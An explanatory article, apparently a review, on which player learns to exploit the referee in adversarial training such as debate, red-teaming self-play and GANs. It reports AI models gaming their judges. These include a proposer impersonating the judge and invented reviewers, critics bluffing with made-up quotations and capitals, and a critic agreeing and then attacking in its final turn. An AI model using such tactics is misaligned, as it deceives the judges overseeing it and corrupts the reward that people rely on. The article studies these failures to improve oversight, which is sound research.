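# Which player learns to exploit the referee in adversarial training games

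## Players, referees and what it means to exploit one

An adversarial training game trains AI systems through competition. Two systems, or two roles of one system, make moves against each other, a referee turns the moves into reward, and a training algorithm adjusts each side to earn more. Researchers use such games to generate realistic images, reach superhuman play at chess and Go, find and fix safety flaws in language models, and supervise models on work that the supervisor could not easily check alone. The games are attractive in all these areas largely because each side gives the other a steady supply of practice at about the right difficulty, which nobody has to write by hand.

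If the referee makes mistakes, a player can earn reward by provoking them instead of doing the task well, and training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. Either player could in principle learn to do this. Which one does varies across published experiments, and researchers disagree about why.

### The vocabulary

A player is a model, or one role of a model, whose reward depends on the contest. The referee is whatever produces that reward, such as the rules of chess, a physics simulator, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), or a large language model instructed to grade. A judge is a referee, either a language model or a person, that reads text and gives a verdict on it. Some referees are frozen, meaning they don't change during training, while others learn along with the players. Ground truth is the correct verdict. Experimenters often know it because they pick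 problems with known answers, but they use it only for measurement, not to train the players.

Most of these games train their players by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct answer, so the algorithm cannot distinguish good work from bad work that got past the referee. If the referee accepts a bad proof, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as a sound one.

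*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\* for the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and r̃ for the proxy reward used in training. The difference between them, r\* − r̃, is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs with high r̃ and low r\*. The survey connects this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argues that no current kind of referee avoids the problem. A reward model fitted to human preferences reduces many values to one number, an AI judge adds its own blind spots, and an automatic checker that tests only final answers accepts correct answers reached by luck.

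In self-play, a model trains against itself, a copy of itself or an earlier version. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, lists four technologies behind superhuman chess and Go: self-play, heuristic planning, adaptive sampling and deep reinforcement learning.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. (If the two rewards always add up to 1 instead of 0, the game is technically constant-sum, but the strategy is the same.) In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose each move with equal probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess. With hidden information, as in poker, or payoffs that are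 not zero-sum, self-play can instead cycle through strategies and end with ones that a new opponent easily beats.

### Four set-ups

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real data and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. The discriminator does well when it labels samples correctly, and the generator does well when the discriminator gets them wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to counterfeiters and police. The discriminator is both the generator's opponent and the only referee. Unlike most referees, it is given the right label for every sample during training, because the experimenters know which images came from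 the dataset. Fakes that fool it therefore become training examples that help it detect similar ones later.

AlphaZero is the standard example of self-play in games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned from random play, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. One network, helped by a tree search, chooses the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules score the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then brings the network's move choices closer to the search's choices, and its predicted result closer to the actual one. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The referee is a short piece of code, and its verdict matches the ground truth because the rules define what winning is. In video games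 and robotics, a simulator does the same job, with more room for bugs.

In automated red-teaming, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, a defender answers them, and a referee, either a safety classifier or a language model, judges the result. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker starts from a seed request and disguises it, making a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The referee then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward for the opposite outcomes. Without harmless seeds, the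 defender could win every round by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. They assume that a bare refusal scores zero, so the defender can always secure at least zero. At equilibrium the attacker already uses the prompts that give the defender its lowest score, so the defender must score at least zero on every other prompt too. But "safe" here means safe "as judged by a reward model", so an equilibrium can contain a harmful answer if the reward model rates it safe.

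Other red-teaming games reward their players differently. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues use two separate models and a judge that compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them singly. They don't set the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker is rewarded only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure and gets zero for an attack that breaks the constraints of the scenario. The defenders are rewarded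 for resisting attacks and finishing their task. OpenAI has used these attackers to train its production models.

In **debate**, a proposer gives a solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge weaker than either reads both and decides. The critic is meant to point out flaws that the judge would miss alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics problems, with one Gemini model as both proposer ("Alice") and critic ("Bob") and a smaller, frozen Gemini model as judge. The judge rules only on whether the final answer is right, and its verdict is sampled eight times. The proposer's reward is r, the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six favourable verdicts give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. An answer key exists but isn't used to train the debaters. The critic therefore earns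 as much for convincing the judge that a correct solution is wrong as for convincing it that an incorrect one is.

### Three ways for a game to become lopsided

If one side starts winning nearly every round, it may have found a way to fool the referee, as people often assume. There are other possible explanations, and the remedy depends on which one is correct.

A player exploits the referee when it raises its reward through the referee's errors, making the verdicts agree less with ground truth. The referee can pass a bad output (a false acceptance) or fail a good one (a false rejection). In debate, the proposer benefits from false acceptances and the critic from false rejections. Likewise, in red-teaming, a defender benefits when the classifier passes a harmful answer, and an attacker benefits when the classifier flags a harmless one. So the kind of error that becomes more common during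 training is good evidence of which player is exploiting the referee.

Beating a weak opponent by legal play is something else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go system. Their adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It does so by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. Most amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a strong Go player in any ordinary sense; it exploits one hole in one opponent. The referee, meanwhile, made no mistake at all. It counted the board and named the right winner. (An earlier adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too soon under a scoring convention for computer Go, and whether that exploits the opponent or the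 rules is harder to settle.)

Training can also stall without either side fooling the other, because a referee that is always right can leave the generator with nothing to learn from. A generator learns from how the discriminator's score changes when a sample changes slightly. If the discriminator separates real from fake perfectly, its score is flat around every fake, and no small change helps. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that under common conditions such a perfect discriminator exists and that, with the original training objective, the generator's learning signal shrinks towards zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

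Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly compare each output's reward with an average. Liu and colleagues, for instance, do this separately for attacker and defender. If every output in a role earns the same reward, the difference is zero and that role gets no training signal from the game. The Go experiments had a milder form of this problem, since a randomly initialised adversary loses almost every game to KataGo. Wang and colleagues got around it by starting with an earlier, weaker version of KataGo and moving to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, a method known as a curriculum.

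These outcomes can also overlap. A critic that gets a judge to reject nearly everything has exploited the referee, and it has also left the proposer with almost the same reward for good and bad solutions. The cases differ in the referee's agreement with ground truth, which falls when a player exploits the referee but need not fall otherwise.

### Measuring it: an invented example

Debate experiments often report the judge's accuracy, which is simply the share of its verdicts that are right. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, instead. It starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects. False positives (FP) are the false acceptances, and false negatives (FN) the false rejections. Then

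MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts carry no more information than chance.

In a made-up example, a proposer submits 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct. At first the judge accepts 50 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so the MCC is (50 × 30 − 10 × 10) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40), or 1,400 / 2,400, about 0.58. Then one player or the other learns to exploit the judge, while the solutions stay equally good.

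| | At first | Proposer exploits the judge | Critic exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (TP) | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Wrong but accepted (FP) | 10 | 34 | 1 |
| Correct but rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 30 | 6 | 39 |
| Proposer's reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Critic's reward | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The proposer's reward rises to 0.92 in one case and falls to 0.09 in the other, while agreement falls by nearly the same amount in both. Reward alone would not reveal the problem, because a proposer that had learned to solve 92 of the 100 problems, with a judge that never erred, would also earn 0.92, and the MCC would be 1.

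The MCC also doesn't show which player is exploiting the judge, but the judge's two error rates do. When the proposer exploits the judge, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts rises from 25% to 85%. When the critic does, that share drops to 2.5%, but the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects rises from 17% to 87%. A developer who tracked only accepted wrong solutions would mistake the critic's exploitation for an improvement in the judge.

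Plain accuracy is a poorer guide than MCC. The judge in the proposer's column is still right 64% of the time, but accepting everything would make it right 60% of the time. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it is less sensitive to this imbalance and reflects exploitation by either player. They define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC over training.

A weakness of that definition is that MCC still depends somewhat on how many solutions are correct. Suppose the proposer in the example got better at mathematics and solved 90 of the 100 problems, while both of the judge's error rates stayed the same. The MCC would fall from 0.58 to about 0.42 even though no one had exploited the judge. A misleading critic can also lower the judge's agreement while the proposer's own solutions keep improving. So a falling MCC is a good reason to suspect exploitation,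 but the case is much stronger when one of the two error rates is also rising.

### Four explanations

None of this bookkeeping predicts which column of the table a real game will end up in. Researchers have offered, or their results suggest, four answers:

- The player who speaks last exploits the referee, because the opponent has no chance to answer the final move.
- The player who learns faster exploits the referee, because it finds the referee's weak spots before the other side can learn to expose the trick.
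- The payoffs decide, because a player who earns reward for a verdict whether or not it is true has a reason to seek false verdicts.
- The referee's own errors decide, because a judge that tends to accept too much favours the proposer and a judge that tends to reject too much favours the critic, whatever the order of play.

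## The view that the player who speaks last exploits the referee

The last speaker in a debate can adapt to everything the opponent wrote, and the opponent cannot reply, so a false claim in the final turn reaches the judge unanswered. If these advantages determine which player learns to exploit the judge, a developer could predict that player from the order of turns.

The best evidence for this view comes from two experiments from 2026. Both trained debaters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, whereas most earlier work prompted existing models to argue without training them. In both experiments, a critic that spoke last learned to win against correct solutions. One team then restrained its critic with a word limit, and the two teams report rather different results.

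### One proposer, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared games with one, two and three turns. In game A, the proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. In AB, a critic replies to the solution before the judge rules. In ABA, the proposer then rebuts the critique before the ruling. As before, the proposer earns r, even when it plays alone, and the critic earns 1 − r. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends. The judge always rules on the original answer, so a rebuttal can defend a wrong answer but can't correct it.

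The model in training, or policy, is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge solves about two thirds of them on its own. The policy starts with slightly lower accuracy but soon passes the judge, so for most of the run the judge is grading a model that is better at math than it is. Each player reasons privately before writing, and the judge and the opponent see only what the player writes.

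On problems held out of training, the lone proposer peaked at 72.6% correct and the proposer facing a critic at 74.7%. For comparison, the team trained another model on the true answers, with no judge at all, and it reached 77.3%. That is roughly the best a judge could hope to achieve, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small, and it is based on three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

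The two setups differed more after accuracy peaked. The lone proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's agreement with the truth (its MCC) fell. With a critic in the game, agreement held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its highest level. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training there.

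### How the lone proposer won

The lone proposer learned to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of a critic that the prompt mentioned but that wasn't in the game. Kenton and colleagues found such impersonation in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solutions also took on an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes included claims that the problem itself was flawed.

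One transcript from late in training concerns a boss who puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time through the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time and has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, counted the possible subsets of the first seven letters and answered 128. This is wrong because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might not receive it until later in the afternoon. The solution then continued with several imaginary reviews, including one in which "Bob can't find flaws". The real judge restated the argument step by step and accepted it without questioning the assumption.

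Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from its inputs.

With a critic present, the proposer no longer behaved this way, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic sometimes did what the designers of debate had hoped. Once, the proposer minimised an expression by plugging in a boundary value that no positive numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and after a long check the judge ruled against the proposer. In another case, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. The critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, which occasionally won it a vote or two but rarely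 a majority.

### The critic without a word limit

Those results come from games in which the critic had to be brief. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work. They attribute the critic's advantage to turn order, because the critic reads the solution and tailors its critique to it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

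To fix this, they capped critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The solution had no cap. All three settings gave similar training curves and peak accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, started using bold type and sometimes dominated the game. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, and if the critic can't explain it, the judge misses it. Kenton and colleagues call this a trade-off and think that without some restriction of this kind, debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default.

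Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. With either prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Its reward was 1 − r in both cases, so conceding to a correct solution earned it almost no reward.

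Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about this exploitation, because at deployment they keep only the proposer's first turn. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, so a critic that lies can still be doing its job if the proposer's solutions improve. They are less happy with the transcripts, in which the critic wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

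### Could slower training explain the benefit?

Part of the steadiness under debate may come from slower training rather than from the critic, since a model that changes more slowly also learns to exploit the referee more slowly. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of the lone proposer's. Only about half of each batch went to training on the proposer's solutions, and the rest went to critiques.

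A rough calculation suggests that the difference in learning rate could matter a good deal. The lone proposer reached 90% impersonation 30% of the way through training. If a quarter of the learning rate meant a quarter of the speed, a lone proposer trained at the debate rate would need 120% of the training run to reach the same level. Learning doesn't scale so neatly, but the obvious control is a lone proposer trained at the lower rate. The comparison doesn't include one, since its three runs differ only in their random seeds.

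Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, though. A slowed-down copy of the lone proposer's run should climb to the same peak and later start to fall. The debate runs climbed higher, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On the same rough assumption, a full debate run covers the first quarter of the lone proposer's course, by which time the lone proposer was probably well on its way to impersonating the judge in most solutions. The proposer in debate showed no such habit even late in training. (A lower learning rate can sometimes raise peak accuracy on its own, so the two extra points are harder to credit to the critic than the absence of impersonation.)

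### The same game with a freer critic

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on a very similar game, in which the critic did much more damage. In that experiment, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The critic spoke last in both versions of the game, one with a proposal and a critique, and the other with a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic added.

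With the Llama model as judge in the four-turn game, verdicts were correct much less often after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal as incomplete or short of the standard of a proof, in strong, repetitive language that had little to do with the mathematics. When the Qwen model was the judge, it could at first tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, but it too began to reject correct ones, though more gradually.

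The most telling detail is how the critic used its two turns. In its first turn, it learned to agree that the proposal appeared correct. In its last, after the proposer had used up its only rebuttal, it declared the proposal wrong, which the researchers call a back-stab. The chance to attack without a reply can explain why the critic waited, whereas its role and reward can't, because they were the same in both turns.

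Meanwhile the proposer's accuracy rose throughout, and with the Llama judge the proposer finished more accurate than a lone proposer trained on the same judge's verdicts but less accurate than a model trained on true answers. A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects nearly everything because the training algorithm compares each proposal with other attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts only need to do better than wrong ones, even if both do badly. In the invented example from the previous section, the judge under the critic's influence still accepted about 13% of correct solutions and 2.5% of wrong ones, a much smaller gap than at first but still in favor of correct solutions.

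This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who cares only about the proposer, but the same kind of takeover destroyed the proposer's accuracy in the preliminary Gemini runs. If a critic wins every round, there are no differences in outcome to learn from. The Qwen results come from one random seed and roughly 100 steps, and longer training might have destroyed the proposer's accuracy there too.

### Why one team saw less exploitation than the other

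The plainest difference between the experiments is the word limit. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, and had two turns in the four-turn game. The Gemini critic had one turn of at most 150 words. This difference may explain much of the experiments' disagreement, given what happened when Kenton and colleagues lifted their word limit.

The difficulty of the problems probably mattered as well. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered its problems before training began, both as a solver and as a judge. An honest critic earns reward only when the proposer is wrong. If the proposer is right 95% of the time and the judge never errs, the critic averages a reward of 0.05 and can raise it only by getting correct solutions rejected. On the harder Gemini problems, between a quarter and a third of the solutions were wrong for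 most of training, so the critic could improve by finding more real errors.

The Qwen team also capped private reasoning at 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to make the easy problems harder for the policy. The cap weakens both the proposer's and the critic's mathematics, but calling a proof incomplete takes very few tokens. If the critic doesn't have enough tokens to check a solution properly, bluster becomes relatively more attractive.

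Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, find that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. This condition fits the view in this section, though they trained no debaters. When Qwen was both critic and judge, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Llama judge seems to have accepted the critic's claims without checking them.

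The two teams' results also differ partly because they compare and emphasise different things. Kenton and colleagues report less exploitation in debate than with a lone proposer, and their lone proposer was very bad. The Qwen researchers track the judge's decline within the debate runs, and they put most emphasis on the proposer's accuracy, which rose in both experiments.

### Giving the last word back to the proposer

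If the player who speaks last exploits the judge, letting the proposer speak last should lead the proposer to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this with ABA. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, ABA did no better than AB, where agreement was not declining anyway. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself.

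The number of turns now made a clear difference. Agreement was most stable in ABA, less so in AB and least stable in A, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. The weakened judge with ABA was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had been with AB. Since AB and ABA are both debates, the reduced learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Both players still used manipulative tactics. In AB, where the critic spoke last, it mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question and put its claims in capitals, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. In ABA, the critic kept bluffing, but the proposer could reply. The proposer's closing turn used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, even though the judge's instructions said to ignore who spoke last. In one sample debate, the critic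 vaguely asked the judge to look hard at a derivative. The proposer accurately replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution, which was correct.

| Game | Last speaker | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| A | Proposer | Proposer impersonates the judge; agreement falls steadily |
| AB, no word limit | Critic | Critic wins almost every round; accuracy collapses |
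| AB, 50 to 150 words | Critic | Agreement holds; critic finds real gaps and quibbles |
| AB, weakened judge | Critic | Critic bluffs and invents quotations; judge is easily swayed |
| ABA, weakened judge | Proposer | Proposer escalates in its rebuttal; agreement holds better than in A or AB |
| Four turns, Qwen debaters | Critic | Critic saves its attack for the end; judge rejects correct solutions |

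Every row of the table contains something that fits the turn-order view. When a player exploits the judge outright, that player spoke last, and the worst rhetoric appears in the final turn whoever has it. But the lone proposer in A is a weak example because, as the only speaker, it is first as well as last. It has no opponent to respond to, and its success could equally come from a judge that accepts too much when nobody objects.

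The ABA result counts against the strong version of the view. The proposer speaks last in both A and ABA, so if speaking last alone determined who exploits the judge, the two games should fail in the same way. But A was the worst of the three games for the judge, and ABA was the best. The earlier critique in ABA seems to have limited any advantage the proposer gained from speaking last. An extra turn also gives the judge more information, and the weakened judge attended more closely to the mathematics in ABA.

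If the last speaker exploits the judge, moving from AB to ABA should turn the judge's mistakes from false rejections into false acceptances. The comparison can't show whether that happened, because Kenton and colleagues track agreement with the MCC, which doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

In these games, the players differ in role and reward as well as in speaking order. The critic speaks after the proposer, knows what the proposer wrote, and gains only from rejection. When it learns to get correct solutions rejected, any of these differences could be the cause. The Qwen researchers blame both the critic's last-mover advantage and its reward, since it gains by persuading the judge that a proposal is wrong and gains nothing by being honest.

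### Order without roles

The effect of speaking order is easier to isolate in debates where both players have the same role. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models argue in pairs about 145 moral and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In the sequential version, the second debater saw the first one's argument in each round before replying. In the simultaneous version, both wrote at once and saw only earlier rounds. The judge favoured the second debater in five of the six sequential pairings, by margins far too large to be due to chance.

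That supports the turn-order view better than either training experiment does, since both players had the same job and won by the same rule. But the design leaves another explanation open. Before a sequential debate, one model read a description of a judge whose opinions clashed with its own, then chose which side to defend. The models often switched sides to please that judge, but the real judge had no such opinions. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, as the method description suggests, the first speaker was often defending something that it, and perhaps the judge, found less plausible. The experiment also can't show exploitation, only influence over the judge, because the questions have no right answers.

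*Debatrix* (2024), which describes a system for judging debates, reports a similar pattern in formal competition debates with four teams. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last one. *Debatrix* suggests that this happens because the last team can refute the others and nobody can refute it.

Any advantage from speaking last probably doesn't come from a simple preference for whatever the judge read most recently, because language models tend to favor the first of two finished texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) notes that earlier studies most often found this preference. In its own tests of four judges, swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. A debater who speaks last can also reply to the opponent, which a summary can't do.

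It is less clear whether human judges favour the last speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates between two language models about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a bias in human judgment, such as a weakness for jargon or length. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, across cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong. So rhetoric can sway people as well as models, but the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of speaking order. It used only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every debate about a given story.

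### Does a rebuttal help before training?

Rebuttals look much less useful in experiments without training than they do in ABA. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about their paper, Elasky and colleagues report that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttal rounds left the judge's performance essentially unchanged. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that weaker judges became less accurate with more rounds, while strong judges did not. In the Gemini experiment, by contrast, it was the weakened judge that gained from the extra turn.

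Training may account for the difference. An untrained critic often concedes when the solution is right, as the Gemini critic did early on, so the proposer has little to correct in a rebuttal. Once the critic has learned through training to invent quotations, the proposer can use the rebuttal to tell the judge that they are invented. Elasky and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out a value for rebuttals during training. If so, a developer who tests the order of turns on untrained models could discard the rebuttal even though it would become useful during training.

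### Tests that would separate order from reward

The Qwen researchers suggest two changes to repair the game, neither of which they had tried when they reported their results. Each would also test this view, because one changes the order of turns but not the rewards, and the other changes the rewards but not the order.

One test of this view is to have both players write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, while still rewarding the critic only for rejections. If the referee then rejected correct solutions much less often, turn order would probably explain much of the problem, but if the rate stayed as high as before, the reward would be the likelier cause. Simultaneous speech is already common in debate research. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses it to avoid favouring the second speaker, citing Carro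 and colleagues. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but their debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, so neither had the critic's job of attacking whatever the other produced.

Simultaneous closings wouldn't remove every advantage of the final turn. Neither player could answer the other's closing statement, so a critic could still agree at first and attack at the end. The proposer's closing would also go unanswered, which makes the game fairer but may not make the judge more accurate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues barred their debaters from introducing new evidence in the closing turns. A similar ban on new objections would do more than simultaneous closings to prevent the back-stab, but in training the ban would probably have to be enforced by the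 same judge that the critic has learned to fool.

The other suggestion is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The critic would still speak last but would have much less reason to exploit that position. If false rejections fell, that would be evidence against turn order as the main cause. However, the proposer has an incentive to call every critique spurious, so a referee must again decide which ones are. A penalty that often hit honest critics would also teach them to withhold critiques, and the referee's false rejections would then fall only in exchange for more false acceptances.

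A simpler test, which needs no new rules, would be to train the same debaters against the same judge in two games that differ only in whether the proposer or the critic speaks last in a long exchange. Neither team has done this. Researchers could add a fourth turn to ABA, for the critic, while keeping the total length of each player's text the same, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately. The turn-order view predicts that the extra turn would lead to more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. If the critic's false rejections were just as common in ABA, where the proposer speaks last, something other than turn order would have to be causing them.

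## The view that the faster learner decides the outcome

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator makes an image and the discriminator scores it. These games become lopsided even though there is no debate in which one network could gain by speaking last. The usual explanation is that the network that learns faster wins, and on this view the remedy is to bring the two learning speeds closer together.

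In a GAN, however, only the generator can exploit the referee, because the discriminator is the referee. The discriminator trains on correct labels, so it can improve only by being right more often. It can ruin the training by learning too fast, but that isn't exploitation. GANs are therefore good evidence on whether relative learning speed determines if exploitation happens, but weaker evidence on which of two players will do it.

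### What the generator minimises

Goodfellow and colleagues write the game as one quantity, which the discriminator D tries to make large and the generator G tries to make small:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x, and the second over the random noise z that the generator turns into images. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. V reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every fake. If it always outputs ½, V is −log 4, or about −1.39.

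Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator learns. Let p_data(x) be how common an image is in the real data, and p_g(x) how common it is in the generator's output. The image contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this is largest when

D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

So if an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the optimal discriminator gives it 0.75. Putting D\* back into the objective gives

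V(D\*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no overlap. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator is therefore minimising this divergence, and it reaches the minimum only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every input.

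Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum after every small change in that distribution. Under this theory, the discriminator should learn much faster than the generator. Their algorithm takes k discriminator steps for each generator step, but they used k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation.

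The measure of exploitation used for debate therefore doesn't carry over directly to GANs. When a GAN has worked perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so its verdicts have an MCC of 0. This means a fall in agreement with the labels can be a sign of success. It makes more sense to say that the generator exploits the discriminator when the generator's images score well but, taken together, still differ from the real data.

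### When the discriminator learns too fast

Arjovsky and Bottou observe that, in practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. Their explanation starts with the number of dimensions in an image. A 64-by-64 color image is a list of 12,288 numbers, or a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A generator that starts from, say, 100 random numbers can reach only a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside that space. Real photographs also seem to lie on a low-dimensional surface, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static.

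Two sheets of paper that cross in a room meet along a line, which has no area. To share an area they would have to line up exactly, and the slightest random nudge would separate them. Arjovsky and Bottou prove more generally that unless the surfaces containing the real and fake images align perfectly, a randomly drawn image of either kind has zero probability of falling where they meet. A discriminator therefore exists that gives 1 to practically every real image and 0 to practically every fake, however close together the surfaces are.

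A discriminator can output 0 throughout the small gap between almost any fake and the nearest real image, which leaves the generator no gradient to follow. The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't provide one either, because it stays at its maximum of log 2 whether the fakes are nearly right or random noise.

No trained discriminator is exactly perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also work out what happens close to perfection. Let ε be a limit on how far the discriminator is from the perfect one, counting errors in both its scores and its slopes, and let M be a limit on how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. Then

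size of the generator's gradient < M × ε / (1 − ε)

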